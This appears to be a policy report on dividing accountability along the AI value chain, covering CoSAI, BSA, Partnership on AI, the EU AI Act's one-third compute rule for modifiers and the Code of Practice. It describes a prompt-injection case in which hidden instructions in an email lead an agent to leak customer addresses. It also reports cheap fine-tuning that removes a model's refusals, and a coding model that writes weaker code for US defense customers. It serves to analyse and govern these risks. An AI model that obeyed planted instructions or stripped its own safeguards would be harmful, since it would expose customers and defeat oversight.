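| Model | Model developer | Training data, adversarial tests, model card, notice of weaknesses |

CoSAI works through an attack much like the one on the retailer. The model developer is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to hidden instructions, and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform company is responsible for keeping its customers' systems apart so that the damage does not spread. The application developer is responsible for the checks and access limits that should have kept the agent away from the addresses. The organisation that runs the agent is responsible for deciding which data it may see and for having a plan for when something goes wrong.

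The retailer fills both of the last two roles, so it is responsible for most of the list. If it had bought a finished agent from a software firm, that firm would be responsible for the connections and permissions. A retailer that reads the framework before choosing can at least see how much work building its own agent would take.

The tool company is accountable for almost nothing. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, which is a sensible default because the retailer chose the tools. But the tool company designed a database that returns fifty addresses in response to one request. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, where toolmakers count as providers of neither models nor AI systems, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to reach them. There may be no contract with a web service that an agent finds while working. Schnurr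 points out that the service's operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. The exemption for open-source suppliers may not cover such a service either, because free services rarely come with an open-source licence.

#### When the agent gets more freedom

CoSAI also grades agents from level 0, where the agent only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across different areas and people review them afterwards. If an employee starts each refund, the agent is at level 1 and the retailer, as the user, is accountable for what the agent does. If an employee approves a plan and the agent carries it out, the agent is at level 2 and the retailer is accountable as the application developer instead. If the agent pays refunds by itself and refers only unusual cases to staff, it is at level 4 and the retailer, as the application developer, shares accountability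 with the platform company.

That is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. It also means the retailer could make the platform company partly accountable for the retailer's refunds just by changing a setting. The platform company would presumably want a say in that. CoSAI specifically recommends contract clauses with the agent platform at level 5, but they seem just as necessary at level 4.

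The framework contains no penalties. CoSAI leaves liability and compensation to law and contracts, and mentions the case of an airline whose chatbot misstated its bereavement fare policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay the customer $812.02. The furniture retailer could likewise have to pay its customers first and then try to recover the money from suppliers whose standard terms exclude such claims.

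### Where the cloud analogy breaks

If an operating system is missing updates, someone can find the fault and fix it, but the leak of addresses may not have come from a faulty component. It is useful for a model to follow instructions in text, for a platform to pass on the whole email, and for a database to answer authorised requests, so each company's choices may have been reasonable. Reed and colleagues use the term "accountability fragmentation" for cases in which several companies contribute to an outcome and no single one can sensibly bear responsibility for all of it.

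CoSAI's method assigns every component an owner and makes whoever joined the components responsible for how they interact. The retailer controls those connections but may know little about the risks its suppliers found. Reed and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with the user, but would also hold suppliers accountable according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

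The two approaches are useful at different times. Before the agent goes live, it helps to require one company to run the combined test, since all four companies may neglect a duty they share. After the leak, holding only the retailer responsible would give the model developer little reason to fix a weakness it knew about.

The cloud model also relies on knowing the parties in advance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* starts from an existing scheme that divides 247 control objectives among five roles. It argues that this scheme does not fully cover agents, because they delegate to other agents, keep memories and use tools across organisations. An agent with lasting memory might read a planted instruction in March and act on it in June, after the retailer has changed platforms. If the agent hands part of a task to another company's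 agent, the retailer may not know which model handled the customer's address.

*Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many-hands problem" and argues that better documents will not solve it, because the companies with formal duties also need the technical means to monitor and override an agent. When agents from different companies interact, no single company can see enough of what happens, so the paper suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect under the AI Act.

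### BSA's three roles, and what developers would disclose

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a position paper from June 2026, has a shorter list of roles. It was published by BSA, the Business Software Alliance, which is the trade association of the enterprise software industry. Developers make models or whole AI systems, integrators build someone else's model into an application, and deployers use the application. BSA argues that responsibilities should fit the role, just as privacy law separates the company that decides why and how to process personal data from the company that processes it on instructions.

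The three roles work well for BSA's examples, such as a video-call program that uses another company's model to summarise meetings. They fit the retailer's agent less well. The retailer is a deployer and probably an integrator too, the platform company could be a developer or an integrator, and the tool company is none of the three. BSA considers deployers generally best placed to check how people use a system, arrange human oversight, review its outputs and receive complaints. That is true of the retailer, since its customers will complain to it first. But if the developer's tests found that the model follows instructions in white text one time in fifty, the retailer is badly placed to learn this beforehand.

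BSA's members in 2024 included OpenAI and Cohere, which develop models, but most, such as Salesforce, Workday and Zoom, sold business software. Its positions suit companies in the middle of the chain. In *Unpacking the AI Stack* (2025), BSA asked for a high threshold before an integrator that alters a model takes on a developer's duties. BSA (2026) also asked the European Commission to separate providers' and deployers' transparency duties more clearly, particularly for agents and other systems that customers configure. Clearer rules would help the retailer too, but it might disagree with BSA about how to divide the duties.

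CoSAI's framework reflects a different group of suppliers. Employees of Google, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic, IBM, Cisco, Intel and Dell helped write it, review it or lead CoSAI's technical work. The listed contributors' employers include no bank or hospital, and the only retailer, Amazon, is also a large cloud provider. CoSAI notes that the paper does not necessarily represent its members' views, but also advertises faster sales and lower support costs as benefits for suppliers.

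Even so, CoSAI asks developers to disclose much more than BSA does. At a minimum, the model developer should give customers model cards, documentation of the training data, bias evaluations, adversarial test results, and an inventory of software components. The agent platform should give them descriptions of how agents behave and how staff can override them, along with an outside audit of security controls. The AI Act's list of what developers must give integrators doesn't include bias evaluations, adversarial test results, or any other test results.

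BSA's June paper has no such list. In a 2025 article, BSA says integrators should pass on "relevant, non-sensitive information" about their changes to a model, which leaves the integrator to judge what is sensitive. In comments to the US AI Safety Institute, BSA (2024) supported sharing a system's key capabilities and limitations, and an overview of its training data. It opposed publishing test results and data sources, and said companies may withhold trade secrets from their customers as well. BSA has a point, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help the next person who writes in white text, but this is mainly a reason not to publish the results. The retailer could receive them under a confidentiality agreement, and BSA itself accepts that information unsuitable for the public can be shared through contracts.

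It is unclear how much CoSAI's longer list would achieve, because it is voluntary and a developer could satisfy the item on adversarial tests with a vague page. The list may be most useful as an attachment to a contract. Reed and colleagues point out that, confidentiality aside, a contract gets suppliers to share what they know only if the customer can specify what it wants and the supplier understands the need. With a standard list, a furniture company that has never heard of prompt injection would still ask for the test results. Reed and colleagues also suggest that regulators could publish guidance on what to request, which would not bind suppliers but would make a refusal harder to defend.

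### Who keeps the agent's logs

After the leak, the retailer needs to find out what happened. CoSAI lists what an agent's records should contain: the agent's identity and session, each use of a tool and the details of the request, the model's reasoning if available, messages between agents, interventions by staff, and attempts to go beyond the agent's limits. Here, the records are spread over four companies. The model developer has the model's input and output text, the platform company has the sequence of steps, the tool company has the requests that reached the database, and the retailer has the original email and the complaints. Unless all four use the same session number, it may be impossible to match the records and work out what happened.

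CoSAI says the customer's governance staff decide whether retention rules apply to the agent's logs, and the infrastructure provider supplies the settings for keeping or deleting them. Here the retailer would decide and the platform company would store the logs. That seems right, but it covers only the platform's copy. The model developer and the tool company may keep their own copies for different periods, so the retailer should set those periods in its contracts.

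#### Who may read them

Having a log does not always mean being allowed to read it. BSA's 2024 comments set out what a model developer can see, depending on how it distributes the model:

- *Through an API*: some of the model's operation, though the purpose may be unclear.
- *Inside another company's online software*: less, because the developer typically doesn't know who that company's customers are, and the company may disguise the data.
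- *On the customer's own machines*: nothing after delivery.
- *As an open-source download*: nothing, including who is using the model.

The platform company in the middle may also be unable to see the attack. BSA says that contracts and privacy policies forbid many online software companies from looking at their customers' data. The platform company could therefore store a complete record of the attack and have no right to open it. BSA concludes that developers generally cannot track misuse and that deployers are better placed to do so. The obstacle is real, but the industry is partly responsible for it, since software companies write many of these contracts. A retailer could agree to automatic scanning for signs of attack without letting the platform's employees read its customers' letters.

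#### Privacy and trade secrets

The logs of a complaints agent are full of personal data. People who want to return a chair give their names and addresses, and sometimes mention health problems such as a bad back. Under EU data protection law, the company that decides why and how to process such data is responsible for the processing, and Reed and colleagues don't think a company can avoid that responsibility by leaving those decisions to an agent. The retailer would need a legal basis for sending complaints to the model developer, and improving the model is a different purpose from settling the complaint. Keeping every detail also makes any leak worse. CoSAI wants an agent's memory limited to what the task needs, which is in tension with its long list of things to record.

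To protect trade secrets, the retailer may keep its refund limits from its suppliers, and the model developer may refuse to show the model's reasoning, which could reveal how the model works. That refusal may matter less than it seems to, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be false, as Reed and colleagues note. For the leaked addresses, the record of tool use is better evidence: the agent opened an email and then queried the database for fifty customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out a limit that applies even to a perfect log: current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

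A workable contract would probably let all four companies see the log's times, session numbers, tools and error messages, which is enough for them to notice that something odd has happened. Only the retailer would routinely see the customers' messages. After a suspected attack, the suppliers could read the relevant messages, but only to investigate it and under a duty of confidentiality. An outside examiner could look at anything that one supplier wanted to hide from another.

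The retailer may not want such a contract. Reed and colleagues observe that thorough monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it, while a company that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A bank that finds bias through monitoring required by its financial regulator may also have documented breaches of data protection law and the AI Act. A regulator that wants companies to read their logs may therefore need to treat those that find and report a fault more leniently than those that never looked.

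Some companies already have regulation that helps them negotiate with suppliers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource IT services to make sure the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, this rule has led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. A bank that runs a complaints agent can cite the rule when it asks for the logs, while the furniture retailer has to rely on its bargaining power.

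## Open-weight models and the companies that modify them

The furniture retailer could download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where the developer couldn't see how it was used, instead of reaching a model through an API. If the retailer also trained its copy on a few years of complaints, it would be a modifier as well as a deployer.

Modified models are common. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the model-sharing website Hugging Face alone.

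### What the developer gives up and the customer gains

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, treats this as the key difference between closed and open models. People can misuse either kind, but the developer of a closed model has more direct ways to notice and respond.

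Publishing the weights also makes repairs slower. Suppose a developer learns that hidden instructions easily fool its model, and prepares a better version. Customers who use the API get the new version when the developer switches over. A company with a downloaded copy keeps the old one until it hears of the fault, installs the new version and repeats any further training it had done. The developer can take the old version off its website but cannot update or delete copies that others have downloaded.

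With an open-weight model, the company depends less on the developer. Nobody else can change its model overnight, which was one of the worries about the hiring tool. Its customers' letters can stay on its own servers, and the model keeps working if the developer closes down or raises its prices. The company can also study the model's inner workings and test it as often as it likes. It can add its own safeguards, such as an open safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful text. If it adds none, it has only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

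Further training can weaken even the safeguards trained into a model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that a modifier can undo this training fairly cheaply and keep most of the model's abilities. Modifiers can also weaken safeguards by accident. In one study, further training on common, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards of both open models and models behind an API. The retailer that trains its copy on old complaints could therefore end up with a less safe model and not notice, unless it repeats the safety tests afterwards.

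### Partnership on AI's map of the open-model value chain

Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups. In April 2024 it held the workshop with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to work out who could do what about the risks of open models. The resulting map has four main actors. Its "model adapter" is a modifier and its "application developer" is an integrator. One of its examples is sexual images of real people that someone makes without their consent:

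| Actor | What it does | What it can do about such images |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and publishes the model | Screen the training data, build in content filters |
| Model adapter | Changes the model | Add content filters |
| Hosting service | Offers models for download, or runs them for customers | Enforce rules against models made for this purpose |
| Application developer | Builds the product | Detect the images, let users report them |

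Social media companies can then limit how far the images spread.

The division of duties has mostly left out hosting services so far. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), when a developer uploads its model to someone else's site, the developer, rather than the site, is the model's provider. But the site can remove a harmful model, and if it also runs models for customers, it can monitor their use, much as the developer of a closed model can. This restores some of the control the developer gave up, though not over people who have already downloaded the model.

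Partnership on AI lists 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm, and names who should lead on each and often who should help. For example, the model provider should lead on safety tests, with support from adapters and application developers. These tests can include deliberately training the model to behave badly before release, since anyone can do the same afterwards. Some of the advice Partnership on AI draws on is to hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because fewer remedies are available once an open model is released.

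Several of the measures are weak for open models. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer rarely sees who breaks it. A hidden watermark in generated text is of little use if people can run the model without the program that adds it. The map recorded an early consensus among workshop participants and imposed no duties. It described the companies that modify models as a young part of the chain that might need closer attention from policymakers as it matured.

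### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a company can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company takes on a model developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the company becomes the provider of the modified model, and so takes on these duties, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a difference if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

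Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a modifier is then

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations.

A company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for further training exceeds the threshold, while one that uses 3 × 10²³, or 1% of the original compute, reaches only about 1/33 of it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which further training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so most modifiers are far below the threshold.

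Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Further training usually doesn't change the number of parameters, so using a third of the original compute takes about a third of the original data. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the modifier would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The retailer's old complaints might come to 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of that. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike.

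#### When the original figure is unknown

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes a model has the capabilities that create such risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, the level at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

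| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the figure | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 × 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁴ | About 3.3 × 10²² |

When a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute, the threshold is three times lower in the first row and about 90 times lower in the second. A developer that doesn't publish this figure can therefore leave a modifier with legal duties the modifier would not otherwise have. The guidelines include methods for estimating compute, and a modifier near the lower threshold has good reason to use them.

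#### What the modifier then has to do

The duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models, including risk assessment and mitigation. The Code of Practice makes some allowance for models similar to one already assessed as safe.

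A company can become a model's provider even without doing any training on it. This happens if the developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may distribute and use the model, and the company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway. A firm that downloads a model should therefore read the licence before it starts work.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule since July 2025. Its website still offered the original text in May 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July summary of the Digital Omnibus by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change for modifiers. It dates the guidelines to both April 2026 and 18 July 2026, but these look like mistakes, since the Commission published them on 18 July 2025. The Commission thinks that few modifications currently meet the threshold, but it expects to adapt its approach as companies use more compute for them.

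### Small changes with large effects

Measuring compute can miss the changes that matter most for safety, because those changes can be cheap. In a joint report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) describe an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's summary of the report, the model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after changes that cost an estimated $4,400.

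Whoever made those changes would be far below the one-third threshold, because a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is a tiny fraction of what it takes to train such a model. Cheap changes can also make a model more capable. In a study that Williams and colleagues discuss, most of the techniques improved test performance more than training with five times the compute would have, and many improved it more than twenty times the compute would have.

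The threshold can also be too strict. A company that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to teach a model legal terminology in all the official EU languages would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, even if the training made the model no better at anything dangerous.

However, compute is only an indication of whether a change is significant. Orrick points out that other factors could also count, and removing a model's safeguards plausibly changes its systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that the $4,400 modifier is a provider. But a well-meaning company has no numerical threshold for judging whether removing safeguards makes it a provider, and someone who removes them to attack a bank will not submit the required documents to the Commission.

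The rule still has considerable advantages. A modifier can determine whether the duties apply before it starts, without expensive tests, and the makers of thousands of harmless derivatives can ignore the rule. The Commission justifies the duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original developer could not have foreseen their effect on systemic risk. By the same reasoning, developers should foresee the effects of small, cheap modifications. The rule therefore works only if developers test for such changes before they publish the weights.

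### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three policies. Their broad definition of modifiers includes companies that add software that makes a model more capable without changing its weights.

A government could put the duties on the original developer, requiring it to consider likely modifications in its risk assessments, leave a margin of safety, check who its customers are and restrict risky further training. Developers are few and well resourced, and many already do some of this. But the regulator could not act directly against a modifier that made a model dangerous. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do training that the parent company is forbidden to do, or protect itself by banning modifications and storing its customers' conversations for long periods. For open models, many of the proposed duties are impractical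 because the developer has no customer accounts to check or monitor. It can still test the model before release, work on safeguards that survive further training, or decide not to publish the model.

Putting duties directly on modifiers would solve the enforcement problem, at least for modifiers that a regulator can find. Conscientious companies would also know what to check, and even a simple register would give governments a better idea of who modifies models and how. The main difficulty is the number of companies. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Small companies might leave the market because of the cost, or ignore the rules hoping that nobody checks. And a modifier that weakened a safeguard by accident may lack the knowledge or access to find out.

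The third policy is to add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness. Guidance needs no legislation, lets a government test requirements before making them compulsory, and may help modifiers press developers for information. Tort law applies only after harm has occurred, so it doesn't burden companies over risks that never cause any. But many small modifiers may never read the guidance, victims would struggle to prove which company in the chain was careless, and courts develop new rules slowly.

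Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including modifications in any law that regulates developers. They would add direct duties only if monitoring shows enough harm from modified models. In 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it.

If direct duties become necessary, they would apply only to people who modify a model that is already regulated. These modifiers would be covered if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable, such as a warning from the developer or the use of a large amount of compute. They would have to register, and then show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it.

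This proposal would cover the $4,400 change, which the EU's compute threshold does not cover, so it seems the better test for the most serious risks. However, it leaves more to the modifier's own judgement, as the paper concedes, and would do no more than the EU rule to stop an anonymous criminal.

### What the House chairs found in American companies

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, illustrates a value chain in which the developer and its customers have no relationship. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, and consulted AI developers, security specialists and federal agencies. They also asked whether American companies have to choose between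 expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. The IANS news agency story *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

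Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the House report, this became public only after an outside developer identified the original. Until then, businesses that used Cursor didn't know they were using Moonshot's model, so they could not have asked about its risks. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warn that anyone can download, adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products, which makes it much harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

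The chairs make five findings. Chinese open-weight models are widely used, accounting for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year, but much of the use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. The chairs also conclude that much of China's progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, that Beijing promotes open models to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks are growing.

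The 12 recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components inside an AI product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

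The report partly argues for industrial policy. It draws a comparison with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment the United States later paid billions to remove, but the comparison is stronger for some uses of the models than for others. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. A downloaded copy also keeps working if the supplier cuts off access, so companies depend on the supplier mainly for future versions. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and expect it to raise costs for American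 companies.

The bill of materials looks useful whatever one thinks of China, because Cursor's customers would have had the same problem if the hidden model had been American, French or Korean.

### What a deployer can learn without the developer's help

A company that downloads a model can read its licence and model card, but the developer may have published little about risks. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on Chinese AI companies, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch.

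European companies may be entitled to more information from model developers than American companies are. The AI Act's duties apply to developers wherever they are based, once their model is on the EU market, and the European Commission counts uploading a model to a public site as one way of placing it on that market. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the duty to provide documentation to integrators, but some Chinese models may not qualify. The House chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts use above a certain number of users is not free and open-source. The developer would then have to write the documentation, and an integrator that did not receive it could complain to the AI Office. It is less certain whether the AI Office could make a developer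 outside the EU comply. In the United States, Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract on which to base a similar request.

A deployer that runs ordinary security tests without naming a customer could miss flaws that depend on who the customer is. In October 2026 the security company Hirundo examined Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba model that writes software. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable program when the request was "for a US defense contractor" than when it was for a Chinese one. When the model was told to write secure code, its programs for the US contractor were still 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

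Hirundo had access to the weights, so it could repair the model itself. It traced the difference to the weights, modified the model, and found that the difference had disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the modified model produced working programs as often as the original. A customer with only API access could have found the fault but would have had to ask Alibaba to fix it.

Hirundo sells this kind of repair, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It has also put its modified version on Hugging Face, where others can download it. Any company that uses it will have to judge Hirundo's changes as well as Alibaba's original model, and should probably repeat the tests with its own name in the request.

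## Cooperation and reuse of risk assessments in the EU Code of Practice

The company that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to teach a model legal terminology, so that it would write better contracts in Maltese, would have to assess risks such as whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The original developer has probably run most of the relevant tests already. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which applies only to models with systemic risk, determines how much of that work the company can reuse.

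### What an assessment involves

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four steps that a signatory, meaning a developer that has signed the chapter, completes before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.
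2. It analyses each risk by collecting research, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it set beforehand and leaving a margin of safety.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Testing is the expensive part of a risk assessment. The tests must be at least state of the art and must bring out all of the model's abilities, including any it might hide during a test. Testers need a relevant PhD, three years of experience or something comparable. The chapter treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, so a team that tested for the four compulsory risks one after another would need 16 weeks. In most cases, the signatory must also bring in outside evaluators. It then writes the Model Report for the AI Office and normally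 updates it at least every six months for its most capable models.

### What signatories recognise and what they promise

Recital (e) of the chapter's preamble sets out a "Principle of Cooperation". In it, signatories recognise that assessing and reducing systemic risk deserves a lot of time and money, and that sharing test methods and infrastructure can save some of both. They also recognise the importance of working with licensees, modifiers and integrators, which may involve agreements to share information about risks, with proportionate protection for sensitive information.

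"Recognise" is weaker than "will", which Samwald and colleagues use in the chapter's measures. No measure requires a signatory to share a test with another company, let it use a testing platform or sign an information-sharing agreement.

| Activity | Status in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Sharing test methods and infrastructure | Recognised as an advantage |
| Working with licensees, modifiers and integrators on risk | Recognised as important |
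| Offering tools that help others reduce a model's risks | One example of a safeguard |
| Assessing systemic risks before release | Promised |
| Giving the AI Office a Model Report | Promised |
| Telling integrators, modifiers and users where to report serious incidents | Promised, if direct channels exist |

The principle may still influence how people read the promises, and companies that want to cooperate can cite it. Some of the material is also easy to share because it is not tied to one model, such as literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts of computing power. For example, several developers could use the results of the same expert panel on biological weapons. The chapter expressly lets signatories use forecasts made with other developers when they estimate how soon their models will reach a higher level of risk.

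Cooperation with integrators would improve the tests. Signatories have to test a model together with tools only for products that someone plans or considers for it, and for existing products they know of that are built on similar models. A signatory that asks the furniture retailer about its complaints agent may therefore have to test a model with access to both an inbox and a customer database. This gives signatories an incentive not to ask, because they then have less to test. A firm promise to ask integrators about their products would have removed that incentive.

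### Tools for other companies, and relief for small ones

Under Measure 5.1, signatories promise appropriate safeguards that suit the way they release a model and can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as further training that removes the model's refusals. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples, including filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and offering tools that other companies can use to reduce the model's risks.

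A safety classifier published with an open-weight model would be such a tool. The developer would pay to build it once, and thousands of integrators could use it. But the developer could choose other safeguards instead and offer no tools. A classifier that runs separately from the model also does little against someone who leaves it out, so on its own it would hardly meet the requirement to withstand attack. It would mainly help careful companies that couldn't afford to build their own.

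The chapter also makes compliance easier for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up. They may put less detail in their Model Reports, as far as their size and capacity require, and give one board member some duties that a larger company would give a committee. They may ask the AI Office for help in finding and supporting outside evaluators. Some may be exempt from certain reporting commitments.

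This relief applies to small companies that have signed the Code and have a systemic-risk model, and there must be few of them. It doesn't help a small software firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model. It also mostly reduces paperwork, while the cost of testing depends on the model. A company with 40 employees needs about as much computing power to test a given model for cyberattack skills as a company with 4,000.

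### When one model can stand in for another

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a signatory skip more of the work if a new model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment. The signatory compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify for the reduced assessment on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

The signatory starts by finding a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

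1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory can see enough of the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

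The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The signatory has gone through the identification step and does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible measurement error. The signatory may disregard a small increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
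3. No known difference between the two models could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other good reason to think that it has risen.

The first and third conditions look easy for the legal-terminology model to meet, as long as the training did not weaken the original model's safeguards. The company would need to check this, and to run the benchmarks to see whether the model meets the second condition.

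A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a given risk does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The signatory does not have to publish a summary of the report for a similarly safe or safer model. It still has to carry out its own assessment, write the report and justify the comparison in it. If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because a serious weakness is discovered, the signatory has six months to find another or take on the full set of duties.

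#### Two weak points

Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having been through the chapter's assessment. This was a practical choice, because otherwise no company would have had a reference model at the start. It should matter less over time, because a new model has to score no higher than the old one, and few companies will want to release a leading model in 2027 that is no more capable than one from early 2025. The exemption is probably most useful for smaller, cheaper or specialised versions.

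The other weak point is the allowance for small increases. A model that passes as similarly safe can apparently become the reference for the next one, since the appendix does not require outside tests of a reference model. If five successive models each score one point higher than the model before on a test of hacking skill, the last scores five points above the original reference model, though each increase looked minor. The last condition on each list should stop an honest company from doing this. Requiring outside tests of the reference model, or a comparison with the first model in the series, would be more reliable.

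### What access to the reference model is worth

Because a signatory must be able to see enough of the reference model, access to information has financial value. The chapter assumes that a signatory has this visibility into every model it developed itself. For another developer's model, it assumes this only if the signatory has all the information needed for the full assessment, including the model's parameters.

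Suppose two companies each want to release a model for legal work, and both choose the same reference model from a large developer. The first company has the reference model's parameters and, under an agreement, the developer's safety information. The second company can access the reference model only through an API. Both legal models would score 58% on a benchmark of hacking tasks, and the reference model's true score is 60%.

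The first company runs both models with the same tools and settings. Its own model scores 58% and the reference model 60%, so it meets this condition. The second company sends the tasks to the developer's servers, where a filter blocks some of them, so the reference model scores only 55% and the company's own model appears three points too capable. Even without the filter, the appendix would require the second company to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and the information it lacks. If it set the margin at five points and the reference model scored 60%, its own model would have to score 55% or less.

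A third company might have downloaded the parameters without getting anything else from the developer.

| | Parameters and safety information | Parameters only | API only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough visibility? | Assumed, if the information is complete | The company has to show it | The company has to show it, with much less evidence |
| Benchmark comparison | Same conditions for both models | Same conditions for both models | Depends on the developer's filters and settings |
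| Knowledge of training and safeguards | From the developer | Partly, through its own tests | From public documents |
| Likely safety margin | Narrow | Wider | Widest |

The appendix does not exclude a company that has only API access to the reference model, but such a company will find it hard to show that it qualifies. It may also be unable to tell whether the AI Office has received the reference model's report, since the chapter does not provide for a public list.

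If outside tests cost about the same for each of the four compulsory risks, the first company could save the cost of all four, while the second might have to pay for them all. A company that qualified on three would pay for one. The comparison also costs money, but lightweight benchmarks are much cheaper than a month of specialists' time.

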